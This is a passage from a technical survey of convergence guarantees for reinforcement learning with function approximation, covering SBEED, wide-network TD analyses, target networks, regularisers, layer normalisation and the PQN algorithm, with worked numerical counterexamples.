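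Step 7 of the online algorithm creates a further difficulty. Data from the new behaviour policy change ℓ, so progress on the old objective need not be progress on the new one. Smoothing makes the policy change more gradually but doesn't remove the feedback between the policy and its data. The theorem applies to each fixed data set separately, and Dai and colleagues prove nothing about the whole sequence of data sets.

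### From a small gradient to accurate values

A second part of the analysis bounds the difference between the learned values and V\*. It assumes that the T transitions come from one long run of a fixed behaviour policy, and that the dependence between distant samples fades exponentially. The bound then has four parts:

| Part | Cause | Stated size |
|---|---|---|
| Approximation | V, π and h can represent only some functions | Depends on the networks and on λ |
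| Smoothing | V\*_λ differs from V\* | Proportional to λ² |
| Statistical | The data are finite | Proportional to 1/√T, ignoring logarithms |
| Optimisation | The learner may miss the best solution for its data | Distance to that solution |

Increasing λ raises the smoothing error, but it also makes the functions the networks must represent smoother. Dai and colleagues expect this to lower the approximation error but do not say by how much.

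The convergence theorem bounds the gradient, but not the optimisation error in the last row, which is the distance to the best solution for the data. With a neural network, the gradient can be zero far from that solution.

The analysis also measures distance in an unusual way. If e(s) is the error in the value of state s, the squared distance is

E[(γE[e(s′)] − e(s))²]

Errors in the same direction largely cancel here, as they do in the Bellman error, so a small distance doesn't guarantee accurate values.

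The bound on the smoothing error does not show that the error vanishes as λ approaches 0. It includes the term 16λ²C², where C is an upper limit on |log π(a|s)| for the optimal smoothed policy, and C can grow as λ shrinks. By the consistency equation, −λ log π(a|s) equals V(s) − q(s, a), which approaches the amount by which action a is worse than the best one. If some action is worse by 1, λC can't fall much below 1 however small λ is, so the term stays at about 16 or more. A tighter analysis might avoid this problem.

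Dai and colleagues conclude that SBEED converges to V\* as λ goes to 0 and both N and T go to infinity, if the approximation error is zero and the feature matrices have full column rank. The rank condition suits linear approximators with fixed features, but it does not guarantee that a network that learns its own features will reach the best solution.

### Experiments

Dai and colleagues tested SBEED on five continuous control tasks: Pendulum, InvertedDoublePendulum, HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. They compared it with TRPO, dual actor-critic (Dual-AC) and deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG). TRPO and Dual-AC learn only from on-policy data, while DDPG can reuse stored transitions, as SBEED does. They reported learning curves averaged over five random seeds, with 50% confidence intervals.

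The SBEED paper reports that SBEED did significantly better than every competitor on all five tasks. DDPG learned well on HalfCheetah and Swimmer but could fail on InvertedDoublePendulum and Hopper. The paper also compares an on-policy version of SBEED with TRPO and Dual-AC, to separate the benefit of reusing data from the other differences. The text again describes SBEED's results as significantly better, but the caption to the curves describes them as "better or comparable".

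The word "significantly" should be read with caution because the comparison uses five seeds and 50% intervals. With five normally distributed results, a 95% interval would be almost four times as wide. Tuning may also have helped SBEED. Dai and colleagues searched over its entropy weight, η, number of steps k, batch size, update frequency and learning rates, but for DDPG they list searches over only the batch size and learning rate.

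Separate tests on Swimmer, with random transitions added, varied one setting at a time. Performance was best at intermediate values of λ, η and k, the number of steps before bootstrapping. The result for λ is what one would expect if too little smoothing makes learning harder and too much biases the values. A larger k brings in more actual reward but makes the targets noisier.

These experiments say little about the convergence theorem, because the algorithm they tested differs from the one in the proof:

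- V and ρ were neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 tanh units, and the Adam optimiser trained both. The learner therefore did not solve the regression exactly.
- The policy updates used the Kullback–Leibler divergence in place of ordinary distance.
- In the off-policy runs, the data changed as the agent learned.
- The search for η covered values from 0.004 to 0.1, far from the η = 1 of the analysis.

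The low values of η also make it hard to attribute the results to the second function. In the example with A, B and C, η = 0.1 gives B a value of 0.53, close to PCL's 0.5 and far from the correct 1. The main comparison used MuJoCo's default settings, under which the simulated physics is normally deterministic, so ρ has little variance to remove. Dai and colleagues left PCL out of that comparison because it is a special case of SBEED, so the curves don't show how much the second function adds on those tasks.

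### Other convergent methods for control

SBEED has a bilevel structure, in which the outer objective for updating V and π depends on the solution of an inner problem, fitting ρ. Actor-critic methods have the same structure, with the critic solving the inner problem and the actor the outer one. Yang, Chen and colleagues describe the convergence of such alternating updates as fragile in *Provably Global Convergence of Actor-Critic*. They study the linear quadratic regulator, where the next state is a linear function of the current state and action plus noise, and the cost is quadratic. A linear policy's value function is then exactly quadratic, which avoids the approximation error of a general neural critic.

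*A Two-Timescale Stochastic Algorithm Framework for Bilevel Optimization* (Hong, Wai and colleagues, 2020) gives a more general analysis, in which the inner and outer variables learn at different speeds, so the learner doesn't have to solve the inner problem afresh at every step. The analysis requires the inner problem to be strongly convex, meaning it has a single minimum and curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. A least-squares critic with linearly independent features meets this condition, but a neural critic generally doesn't, because swapping two different hidden units gives a second minimum, and the same difficulty arises with SBEED's second function.

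Zap Q-learning takes another route and corrects the direction of the ordinary update. It estimates how the average update changes with the parameters, in the form of a matrix of derivatives, and multiplies each update by minus the inverse of that matrix. This is a noisy version of Newton's method for finding a point where the average update is zero. In the example with estimates w and 2w, data from the first state only and γ = 0.9, the average update is 0.8w, which makes TD learning diverge. Its derivative is 0.8, so the corrected rule gives

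w ← w − α(0.8w)/0.8 = (1 − α)w

which converges to 0.

In *Zap Q-learning with Nonlinear Function Approximation*, Chen, Devraj and colleagues (2019) prove that the method is consistent under a non-degeneracy assumption, even with a nonlinear approximator. In tests on problems from OpenAI Gym, it converged quickly with neural networks of various sizes. The theorem applies to Q-learning without entropy smoothing, so it avoids SBEED's smoothing bias. However, reaching a point where the average update is zero doesn't guarantee a good policy. The method also has to estimate a full matrix of derivatives, which has a million million entries for a network with a million parameters. SBEED needs only gradients, whose size grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

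C-DQN, a convergent version of DQN, stays closer to standard practice. In *Convergent and Efficient Deep Q Network Algorithm*, Wang and Ueda (2021) show that DQN can diverge in realistic settings, but argue that existing gradient-based methods learn so poorly that they fail on simple tasks. For each transition, C-DQN computes two squared errors, one with a target from the delayed copy of the network and one with a target from the current parameters. It minimises the average, over transitions, of the larger error. Refreshing the delayed copy makes the first error equal to the second, which was already no greater than the larger of the two, so a refresh never raises the loss. If training between refreshes doesn't raise it either, the loss must converge, although the parameters may not.

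Wang and Ueda report that C-DQN works with discount factors of about 0.9998, for which rewards matter over roughly 5,000 steps. It also learned several difficult Atari games that DQN failed to solve. But one of its two errors is the squared TD error, so random transitions can bias its estimates. In the example with A, B and C, if all estimates start at 0, C-DQN stops at 1/2 for B and −1/2 for C, like gradient descent on the squared TD error. *Control of Continuous Quantum Systems with Many Degrees of Freedom* (2022) acknowledges that C-DQN doesn't converge exactly to the optimal Q-function on stochastic tasks and lists this as an open problem.

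More recent gradient methods, such as Gradient PPO and QRC(λ), have kept a second function like SBEED's but not its entropy-smoothed objective.

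## Convergence proofs for very wide networks

SBEED and the gradient TD methods change the update to make it converge. Another approach keeps the ordinary TD update and makes the network very wide, with many units in each hidden layer. A wide network can fit new values with only small changes to each weight, and over such small changes its output is almost linear in the weights. The on-policy convergence argument for linear approximators then nearly applies.

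### Why a wide network is almost linear

Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, study a network with one hidden layer of m rectified linear units:

Q(x; W) = (1/√m) Σ bᵢ max(0, wᵢ·x), with the sum over i from 1 to m

The input x is a vector of length 1 that encodes the state and action. Each bᵢ is set to +1 or −1 at random and then stays fixed. The learner trains only the weight vectors wᵢ, which together make up W. They start out random, with a length of about 1.

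Suppose training has to raise the output at one input x by 1. About half the units are active there (wᵢ·x is positive). If each active weight vector moves by 2/√m, along x where bᵢ is +1 and against it where bᵢ is −1, the output rises by (1/√m) × (m/2) × (2/√m) = 1. Each active weight vector moves by 0.2 if m is 100, but only by 0.002 if m is a million. W moves a total distance of √2 in both cases.

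Over such a short distance, a first-order expansion around the initial weights W₀ is accurate:

Q(x; W) ≈ Q(x; W₀) + ∇Q(x; W₀)·(W − W₀)

The gradient ∇Q(x; W₀) doesn't change during training, so it acts as a fixed feature vector φ(x), which is random because W₀ is. For this network Q(x; W₀) equals φ(x)·W₀, so the right-hand side is simply φ(x)·W, and the TD update becomes

W ← W + α[r + γφ(x′)·W − φ(x)·W]φ(x)

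This is linear TD, so the curvature term in Gallici and colleagues' stability test is zero, and the update is stable with on-policy data.

The expansion is wrong only for units that have switched between active and inactive since the start. If W has moved by at most B in total, at most on the order of B√m units have switched, which is a small share of m when m is large. Cai and colleagues show that the mean squared error of the linear approximation is at most proportional to B³/√m. Halving the bound on the root-mean-square error therefore takes 16 times as many units.

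### The theorem on neural TD

Cai and colleagues prove convergence under these conditions:

- The transitions are independent samples from the long-run distribution of the policy under evaluation. An appendix extends the result to consecutive transitions.
- The probability that an input lies within a distance τ of any given plane through the origin is at most proportional to τ. This prevents many inputs from lying at the switching point of the same unit. It also rules out problems with finitely many states, because some plane passes exactly through any given input.
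- After each update, the learner pulls W back into a ball of radius B around W₀.
- The final network uses the average of the weights over all of training.

After T updates, the expected squared distance between the learned values and their target is at most

16(B² + σ²)/[(1 − γ)²√T] + O(B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4))

where σ² bounds the variance of the update. If every update were exactly the average update, the first term would shrink like 1/T. With B² + σ² = 1, the first term falls to 1 after 2.56 million updates for γ = 0.9, and after 25.6 billion for γ = 0.99. Actual learning may be much faster, since this is only an upper bound.

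The "global optimum" in the title minimises the projected Bellman error, where the projection is onto the linearised networks in the ball. This is the fixed point of linear TD with random features. It may not be the best neural network, and it equals the true value function only if the linearised network can represent that function. Otherwise, its root-mean-square error is at most 1/(1 − γ) times the smallest error the linearised network could achieve, the same factor as for ordinary linear TD(0).

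A larger B lets the network represent more value functions but makes the linear approximation less accurate. If B doubles, the network needs 1,024 times as many units to keep B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) constant.

The theorem measures the distance between value functions and not between weights, so it avoids the earlier difficulty with swapped hidden units.

### Neural Q-learning

*A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) extends the approach to Q-learning with deep networks in which every layer is trained, using consecutive transitions from a fixed policy. It bounds the mean squared error relative to Q\*, averaged over training, by the sum of three terms. Up to logarithmic factors, the first shrinks like 1/√T, where T is the number of training steps, and the second like m^(−1/6), where m is the network width. The third is an approximation error.

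Like the earlier theorem on linear Q-learning, theirs requires the data to cover the greedy actions. With Σ and Σ\* defined as before, except that Σ\*(W) now uses the actions for which φ·W is largest in absolute value, the condition is

Σ > cγ²Σ\*(W), for some c > 1 and every W

No multilayer network of rectified linear units satisfies this strict inequality. Scaling one layer up and the next down by the same factor leaves the output unchanged, so both sides are zero in some direction of weight space. The argument also works with ≥, but even that is restrictive. If the features are rich enough for the learner to change the value of any single action in a state without affecting anything else, the policy that gathers the data must take that action with a probability above γ². With γ = 0.99, every action would need a probability above 0.98, which is impossible if there are two or more actions.

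In a finite problem, a sufficiently wide network generally has features this rich. Widening the network therefore makes the linear approximation more accurate but the condition on the data harder to meet. Cai and colleagues use a slightly weaker condition for their Q-learning theorem. They call it strong, but know of no weaker one, even for linear approximators.

Width alone does not remove the approximation error in neural Q-learning, although Xu and Gu claim that the method finds the optimal policy if the network is wide enough. Their theorem keeps each layer within a distance of order 1/√m of its initial weights, where m is the network's width, while the length of the gradient grows only like √m. The linearised output can therefore change by at most a constant independent of m. If the optimal values are further than that from the initial outputs, some error remains at any width. The bound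 multiplies the mean square of this error by 3/(1 − γ)², which is 30,000 for γ = 0.99.

### What fixed features cost

The main objection to these proofs is that the features never change, whereas practitioners use deep networks largely because the hidden layers learn useful features. In the network of Cai and colleagues, a correction at x changes the estimate at another input x̄ in proportion to φ(x)·φ(x̄). For a very wide network, this product approaches

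cos θ × (180° − θ)/360°

where θ is the angle between the two inputs. The rewards have no influence on it, and neither does anything the agent has learned. If two inputs are 5° apart, a correction at one changes the other's estimate by 97% as much.

This is useful when similar inputs have similar values, but two almost identical game screens can show a ball that has just hit the paddle and one that has just missed it. W must move by about 1.4 to raise both estimates by 1, but by 11.3, about eight times as far, to raise one by 1 and lower the other by 1. If B grows by the same factor, keeping B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) constant takes about a billion times as many units. A network that learns its features could learn to represent the two screens very differently.

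Cai and colleagues answer that the linearised class is large. As the width grows, it includes a rich set of functions, a ball in a reproducing kernel Hilbert space, and TD recovers the true value function if it is in this set. They call overparameterisation "a blessing" and regard their theory as support for the success of large networks. But this reply concerns what the network can represent, and the example with two screens shows that the required width can still be enormous.

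Neither they nor Xu and Gu measure how far a trained value network moves from its initial weights, so their papers provide no direct evidence that deep reinforcement learning operates in this regime. The bounds are also weak for networks of ordinary size. For the 64-unit layers in the SBEED experiments, m^(−1/4) is 0.35 and m^(−1/6) is 0.5. Reducing these terms to 0.1 would take 10,000 and 1,000,000 units, respectively. *An Improved Finite-time Analysis of Temporal Difference Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2024) still describes the gap between practice and theory as significant.

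### Analyses in which the features move

Mean-field analysis also considers very wide networks, but it divides the sum over units by m instead of √m. In the earlier example, each active weight vector then has to move by 2 to raise the output by 1, however wide the network is, so the features change during training. *Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020) applies this approach to TD learning with a two-layer network. As the width goes to infinity and the step size to zero, a probability distribution over weights replaces the individual units, and a partial differential equation describes how it moves. For gradient descent on a fixed loss, the corresponding equation steadily lowers an energy, but the TD equation has no such energy, so a convergence proof needs another argument.

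*Rethinking Neural Network Learning Rates* (Zeng, Bhatt and Ganesh, 2026) allows the features to change during training in networks of any width. The hidden layers learn slowly, while the final linear layer learns quickly and so stays close to the best fit for the current features. The paper gives a full proof for training on a well-defined loss, such as squared error in regression. The proof assumes independent samples, a loss that is strongly convex in the final layer's weights, and weights confined to bounded convex sets.

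The theorem uses step sizes proportional to k^(−3/5) for the body and k^(−2/5) for the final layer. The smallest expected squared gradient of a smoothed version of the loss over the first k updates then falls like k^(−2/5), so a tenfold reduction takes about 300 times as many updates. The theorem guarantees only an approximate stationary point, whereas the theorem on neural TD guarantees a global optimum for fixed features.

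For TDC, Zeng and colleagues give the gradients and the algorithm but only sketch the convergence proof. They write that "an analysis similar to" the one for their main theorem can establish the same rate. That result would be a step towards the missing proof for nonlinear TDC, but it would cover only on-policy data.

The sketch also assumes that the outputs of the last hidden layer stay linearly independent by a fixed margin for every permitted setting of the body. This restricts the permitted set considerably. A convex permitted set cannot contain both a network and the same network with two units of that layer swapped, because it would also contain their midpoint, where the two units are identical.

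Zeng and colleagues say their theory doesn't cover ordinary TD and Q-learning because neither minimises a well-defined loss. They still tested deep Q-learning on four Atari games. Training the final layer at a higher learning rate than the other layers did as well as or better than using either rate for the whole network.

### Assuming a contraction

*A Contraction Framework for Stochastic Operators with Bootstrapping* (van der Werf, Rozada and Marques, September 2026) replaces the assumption of linearity with one about the update. The learner computes its targets from a frozen copy of the weights and refreshes the copy every K updates, so K = 1 is ordinary TD. With the copy held fixed, the average update must multiply the distance between any two settings of the weights by at most q < 1. Moving the copy by some distance must change the result of the average update by at most L times that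 distance.

Without noise, the weights converge if L < 1 − q. In the example with estimates w and 2w and data from the first state only, q = 1 − α and L = 2αγ for small α. The condition is then γ < 1/2, which is exactly the range in which TD converges in this example.

With noise, a slightly stricter condition ensures that the root-mean-square error shrinks geometrically to a floor, which is proportional to √α for linear TD with K = 1. The proof covers any K and allows the noise to grow with the weights, so there is no need to assume that the weights stay bounded. The proof is complete for independent samples, but van der Werf and colleagues leave consecutive transitions to a later paper.

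The paper's simulations cover only linear TD, in a problem with two states and γ = 0.2. For K = 1, its formula gives an error factor of about 0.62 per update. For K = 5, the factor is 0.24 per refresh, or about 0.75 per update, so a larger K reduces the error more per refresh but uses more data.

Van der Werf and colleagues assume the contraction for nonlinear approximators and do not claim that it holds in general. An ordinary neural network can satisfy this assumption only trivially. A contraction has a single fixed point, so swapping two units in a layer must leave that point unchanged. All units in the layer are therefore identical there, and the layer can represent no more than a single unit could.

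### Off-policy data

Making a network wider does not solve the off-policy problem, because linear TD can diverge on off-policy data even with fixed features. A natural remedy is to use a wide network with a gradient TD method, but Wahab and colleagues wrote in February 2026 that they knew of no global convergence proof for these methods.

Wahab and colleagues needed a convergence proof for an exploration method that gives a bonus for unfamiliar actions. The agent learns to predict a random network f whose values it already knows, and the remaining error determines the bonus. The rewards for this task are f(x) − γf(x′), which makes f the exact value function. Since the learner can represent f, there is no approximation error, and the theorem of Cai and colleagues guarantees convergence to f for a fixed policy with on-policy data. But the exploration method learns off-policy, and both its policies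 change during training. The bonuses always fell to zero in the experiments, though Wahab and colleagues know of no theory that guarantees this.

*Provably Efficient Neural GTD for Off-Policy Learning* (Wai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyses a gradient TD method that trains two wide networks, one for the values and one for an auxiliary function. For two-layer networks of rectified linear units, it proves that the method finds an approximately optimal solution to the off-policy Bellman error problem as the width goes to infinity. The proof does not settle what happens at ordinary widths.

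## Target networks, normalisation and other stabilisers

Practitioners rarely use methods with convergence proofs. Most keep the semi-gradient update and try to stabilise it with techniques such as a delayed copy of the network for computing targets, longer returns, weight decay, or normalisation layers. Some of these techniques remove a cause of divergence while others only keep the estimates bounded, and a training curve doesn't always show the difference.

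### How often deep Q-learning diverges

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad* (2018), van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games to measure how often values diverge in practice. They tried 336 settings per game, with three runs of about 20 million frames per setting. They clipped rewards to between −1 and 1 and set γ to 0.99, so no true value could exceed 100. An estimate beyond 100 must therefore be wrong, and they call this soft divergence.

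"Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad" compares four ways of computing the target. They differ in whether the current network or a delayed copy chooses the best next action, and in which of the two estimates that action's value. This matters because the maximum of noisy estimates is too high on average. If two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently +1 or −1 with equal probability, the larger estimate averages 0.5. Double Q-learning reduces this bias by choosing the action with one network and evaluating it with the other.

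Ordinary Q-learning, which uses the current network both to choose the action and to estimate its value, diverged softly in 61% of runs. The share fell to 33% when the target network chose the action and the current network estimated its value. The two variants that used the target network to estimate the value were the most stable. One of them, double Q-learning, diverged softly in about 10% of runs.

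The other settings each changed one part of the deadly triad:

- **Bootstrapping.** With one-step returns, 94% of Q-learning runs diverged softly. With ten steps of actual reward before bootstrapping, 21% did.
- **Off-policy data.** DQN learns from a store of past transitions, called a replay buffer. Prioritised replay draws transitions with large TD errors more often, which moves the data further from what the policy would generate. It raised the share from 52% to 77% for Q-learning and from 2% to 23% for double Q-learning.
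- **Function approximation.** Van Hasselt and colleagues expected larger networks to behave more like tables. Instead, the share for Q-learning rose from 53% with small networks to 67% with larger ones.

In many runs the estimates passed a million and then fell back below 100. Van Hasselt and colleagues reproduced this pattern with a version of the two-state example in which the second state leads back to itself. With estimates w and 2w and γ = 0.9, w grows forever even if the learner updates both states equally often. They then added a second parameter u, which changes the estimates to w(1 + u) and w(2 + u). While w is large, u rises quickly, which lowers the ratio of the second estimate to the first. Once this ratio has fallen from 2 to about 1.3, the updates start to shrink w, and both estimates return to 0. Extra parameters can therefore let a learner recover from a divergence that would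 otherwise continue.

No run produced estimates too large for the computer to represent. This is weaker evidence that the estimates are bounded than it seems, because the Adam optimiser normally moves each parameter by at most about the step size per update. With a step size of 0.0001 and roughly 1.25 million updates, a weight could move by only about 125 in total. Estimates from a four-layer network can still become enormous under this limit, but unlike those in the two-state example, they can't keep growing exponentially.

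Runs with soft divergence usually scored worse, though some Q-learning runs played reasonably well with value estimates around 1,000, presumably because the actions were still ranked correctly. The largest networks had the most unrealistic values under Q-learning and also produced the best scores. The best configuration used ordinary Q-learning without a target network, with ten-step returns, a large network and unprioritised replay.

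### Learning as a sequence of regressions

A target network is a copy of the value network with its own parameters θ. The update becomes

w ← w + α[r + γV(s′; θ) − V(s; w)]∇V(s; w)

and every K updates the learner sets θ to the current w. Some algorithms instead move θ a small fraction of the way towards w after each update.

While the target network's parameters θ are fixed, the target doesn't depend on the learned parameters w, so the update is true gradient descent on a squared error. This removes the difficulty with semi-gradients within each round. If the number of updates per round, K, is large enough for the regression to finish, the round ends at the best available fit to TV, where T is the Bellman operator and V is the old copy's value function. Over many rounds, the learner repeatedly applies the Bellman operator and projects the result, and the sequence of copies converges only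 if repeating this combined step converges.

Finishing each regression therefore leads to convergence in Baird's counterexample, where the weights can match any targets, but not in the example with w and 2w. Fellows and colleagues tested Baird's counterexample with γ = 0.99 and a step size of 0.01. The weights diverged when they refreshed the target network every 1, 5 or 10 updates, and converged when they refreshed it every 500 or more.

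In the example with w and 2w, projection itself causes the divergence. With data from the first state only and γ = 0.9, the regression target is 1.8θ. After K updates,

w = [1.8 − 0.8(1 − α)^K]θ

The factor in brackets exceeds 1 for every K, so w still grows with a target network, but more slowly. With α = 0.1 and K = 50, w grows by a factor of 1.8 over 50 updates, compared with 47 for ordinary TD learning.

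When learning converges, a target network also does not change the solution it reaches. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) makes this point for linear approximators, which still converge to the TD fixed point when the data are on-policy.

The delay in updating the target network can also slow learning. In a table with one-step targets, information about a reward moves back by at most one state per refresh. Van Hasselt and colleagues refreshed the target network every 10,000 frames. At that rate, information about a reward 100 steps away would take at least a million frames to reach the starting state. Ten-step returns would cut this to 100,000. Ghiassian and colleagues found that adding a target network made Q-learning perform worse on small control problems where it already did well.

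Piché, Thomas and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Gap Between Target Networks and Functional Regularization*, interpret the target network as a hidden regulariser. The update above equals the ordinary TD update plus

αγ[V(s′; θ) − V(s′; w)]∇V(s; w)

In the two-state example, this extra term pulls w back towards its old value. Piché and colleagues argue that the implicit regulariser is inflexible and not convex. They replaced it with an explicit penalty that is convex in function space and has an adjustable strength, and report better sample efficiency and performance than with target networks.

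### What the target-network theorems add

Because a target network alone can't guarantee convergence, each proof adds something else. Chen, Clarke and Maguluri (2022), in *Target Network and Truncation Overcome the Deadly Triad in Q-Learning*, add clipping. They give an example with two states, two actions and a single parameter. The first action always leads to the first state and the second action to the second state. The rewards are 1 and 2 in the first state and 2 and 4 in the second, and the estimates are the same four numbers multiplied by θ. If the data contain every state and action equally often, each finished regression changes a positive θ to

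1 + 1.2γθ

which grows without bound when γ is above 5/6. The example has full coverage of states and actions, so more exploration wouldn't help.

One remedy is to clip the target network's estimates to the largest possible return before using them in a target. With γ = 0.9 and rewards of at most 4, that limit is 40. Clipping makes θ converge to about 12.3, which is also the estimate for the first action in the first state. The true optimal value of that action is 35.2. The greedy policy is still optimal because it always takes the second action.

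For linear Q-learning with target networks and clipping, Chen and colleagues bound the expected largest error by the sum of four terms. The first comes from the starting point and is multiplied by γ at each refresh of the target network. The next two come from unfinished regressions and sampling noise, and are reduced by longer rounds between refreshes and smaller steps. The last is e/(1 − γ), where e is the largest error that projection and clipping can introduce in one round. Apart from this last term, reaching an error of ε takes a number of samples proportional to 1/ε², ignoring logarithms. The theorem assumes that the data come from one long run of a policy that takes every action with positive probability and keeps visiting every state. Unlike the earlier theorems on linear Q-learning, it doesn't require the data to cover the greedy actions especially well.

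The result is strong when e is small. For a table, or for features that can represent every set of values, e is 0 and the estimates can come as close to Q\* as desired. The same would be true of a network large enough to fit every target, provided the data covered every state and action. But in the example with four estimates, e is 14.4 and the last term is 144. Clipping alone limits the error to 80, so here the theorem guarantees only that the estimates end up somewhere in the clipped range.

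Zhang, Yao and Whiteson (2021), in *Breaking the Deadly Triad with a Target Network*, add a ridge penalty, which pulls the weights towards 0 with strength η. Their copy moves slowly after the main weights, and two projections keep both sets of weights bounded. For a fixed policy, the weights converge to the solution of

(A + ηI)w = b

where A and b describe the average TD update, as before. The theorem requires features that are small relative to √η. Zhang and colleagues note that rescaling the features can satisfy this, but making every feature ten times smaller has the same effect on the estimates as making the penalty a hundred times stronger.

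Their theorem for control lets the agent gather data with a policy that changes with the copy's estimates. This is closer to practice than most analyses of Q-learning, which fix that policy. But the limit on the features' size then also depends on the size of the region that contains the weights, and may be very small.

The penalty can improve a bad fixed point. Zhang and colleagues computed the solutions for Kolter's example and found that, without a penalty, the error became arbitrarily large when one state made up about 71% of the data. The error still spiked with η = 0.01, but not with 0.02 or 0.03. Chen and colleagues object that the penalty in effect solves a different problem, with a smaller discount factor, so some error remains even when each state has its own entry in a table. In the earlier example of a single state with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9, a penalty of η = 0.1 lowers the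 estimate from 10 to 1/(0.1 + 0.1) = 5, as if γ were 0.82 and the reward 0.91.

Fellows and colleagues try to avoid this bias by penalising the difference between the current weights and the copy. The penalty disappears once the two agree, so the TD fixed points don't move. They show that target networks make no difference to convergence if the step size shrinks to zero, because many tiny steps between refreshes add up to almost the same movement as ordinary TD. With a fixed step size, a large enough K can stabilise learning where ordinary TD diverges, even for nonlinear approximators. The weights then approach a fixed point, but noise leaves some error, which a smaller step size reduces.

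This theorem requires the fitted method to be stable, meaning that the parameters would converge if each regression were run to completion. It also requires the regression loss to curve upwards in every direction. Fellows and colleagues claim that their regularisation can always provide this stability, so that tuning α and K is enough for any environment, data or approximator. The one-parameter example contradicts this. With a distance penalty of strength η, each completed regression multiplies w by (1.8 + η)/(1 + η), which exceeds 1 for every η. Their full regulariser also mixes in a TD update with the roles of the two networks exchanged, but this can't stabilise the example either unless the regression itself diverges.

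The table shows the effect of each addition on two problems, with γ = 0.9 and each regression run to completion. The first problem is the example with w and 2w, starting from a positive w and using data from the first state only. The second is the single state with a reward of 1. The clipping limit is 10, and both penalties have η = 1.

| Addition to the target network | Studied by | w and 2w (true values 0) | Single state (true value 10) |
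|---|---|---|---|
| None | van Hasselt and colleagues | w grows 1.8-fold per refresh | 10 |
| Clipping | Chen and colleagues | w settles at 9 | 10 |
| Ridge penalty | Zhang and colleagues | w settles at 0 | 0.91 |
| Penalty on distance from the copy | Fellows and colleagues | w grows 1.4-fold per refresh | 10 |

Clipping keeps the estimates within bounds but doesn't remove the cause of the divergence, so w settles close to the clipping limit. The ridge penalty counteracts the cause, but it makes the answer far too small in the second problem. Zhang and colleagues found that, in Baird's example, learning with a target network converged without any penalty, while learning with a mild penalty and no target network still diverged. They do not settle when the penalty can be dropped.

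### Layer normalisation

For each input, layer normalisation (LayerNorm) subtracts the mean from a layer's outputs and divides by their standard deviation. Gallici and colleagues also divide by √k, where k is the number of units, so that the feature vector has length at most 1. They use this to bound both terms of their stability criterion.

Let a and b be the rates at which the estimates at the current and next states change when the weights move in some direction. For a single transition, the off-policy term is

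γab − a² = (γb/2)² − (a − γb/2)²

and so it can't exceed (γb/2)². Without normalisation, b can be as large as the features at the next state. With features of length at most 1, and no further activation that enlarges them, a movement of length 1 in the last layer's weights gives a b of at most 1. The last layer's contribution is then at most γ²/4, which is about 0.2 for γ = 0.9, however far the data are from the policy under evaluation. The hidden layer's contribution shrinks like 1/k. The nonlinear term shrinks like 1/√k, because the curvature of the network fades as it gets wider.

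LayerNorm therefore limits the off-policy term but doesn't make it negative, so value estimates can still diverge off-policy, though slowly. Suppose two states both lead to a third, every reward is 0, and all three feature vectors have length 1. The vectors of the first two states point 60 degrees to either side of the third state's. If the learner updates only the first two states, with equal frequency, the sideways parts of their vectors cancel. Their estimates approach half the third state's estimate, while their targets are 0.9 times it. On average, each update multiplies the third state's estimate by 1 + 0.2α, so it grows without limit.

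To make the term negative, Gallici and colleagues add weight decay, which pulls the weights towards 0 and works like the ridge penalty. Their theorem needs a decay slightly stronger than γ²/4 on the last layer, and this distorts the values considerably. For the single state with a reward of 1 and a fixed feature vector of length 1, the estimate becomes

1/(1 − γ + γ²/4)

This is 3.3 instead of 10 for γ = 0.9, and 3.9 instead of 100 for γ = 0.99.

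The theorem also applies some decay to the hidden layer, which has a more serious consequence. If every weight is 0, LayerNorm outputs 0, so the value estimate, its gradient and the decay are all 0. Zero weights are therefore a fixed point whatever the rewards are. But the stability criterion allows only one fixed point in a convex region. If the region includes zero weights, as a ball around the origin does, the theorem guarantees that training converges to a useless value estimate of 0 in every state.

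The other conditions are a single hidden layer, smooth activations, a width above some unspecified number, bounded weights and shrinking step sizes. The derivation assumes a fixed policy, so it doesn't cover the maximum in Q-learning.

Gallici and colleagues recommend using weight decay sparingly, starting with the last layer, because it pulls the estimates towards 0. In their test on Baird's example, LayerNorm with a little decay converged, while the unregularised version diverged. Most of the improvement came from LayerNorm, and decay alone made little difference. In every other environment they tested, LayerNorm was enough without decay. The convergence proof requires decay, so it doesn't cover those agents. The bound on the off-policy term is a better explanation of their stability, since it holds without decay.

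### Q-learning without a target network or a large store

Gallici and colleagues built the parallelised Q-network (PQN) on this analysis. It uses neither a target network nor a large replay buffer, and its network usually includes LayerNorm. PQN runs many copies of the environment at once and trains on the newest transitions before discarding them.

Replay has mixed effects on stability. Sampling old transitions at random makes successive updates less similar, but the data come from a mixture of past policies. PQN instead gets varied data from parallel environments. These data stay close to the current policy, although learning is still off-policy. PQN uses λ-returns as targets, which reduce the influence of bootstrapping.

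On a ten-game Atari benchmark, PQN outperformed PPO in final score and trained in 1 hour instead of 2.5. With the same number of frames, it also beat double DQN, both with and without prioritised replay, using about 780,000 gradient updates instead of 12.5 million. On all 57 games, it reached the median score of Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to DQN, after an extra 100 million frames. Rainbow needs about three days per game, and Gallici and colleagues estimate that PQN is about 50 times faster. PQN reached human-level scores in 40 of the 57 games and did poorly mainly in games that are hard to explore.

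PQN's advantage in speed is clearer than its advantage in learning from limited data. Rainbow still needed somewhat fewer frames than PQN, and the Atari results come from three random seeds. In Craftax, a survival game with many tasks, PQN scored 16% of the maximum and PPO scored 15.3%, both with recurrent networks.

Gallici and colleagues also changed one component at a time. On the ten Atari games, LayerNorm clearly improved performance. Setting λ to 0.65 worked much better than one-step targets, in line with the effect of longer returns in DQN. Adding a buffer of a million transitions did not change final performance but made training about six times slower. Batch normalisation, which rescales each unit using the other inputs in the batch, sometimes hurt performance, although it helped in Craftax when applied to the network's input.

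PQN normalises the network and also reduces two parts of the deadly triad, so we can't credit its success to LayerNorm alone. Gallici and colleagues list convergence among PQN's advantages over DQN and PPO, but their theorem doesn't cover PQN's changing policy or its usual setup, which has no weight decay.

### Value blow-up at high update ratios

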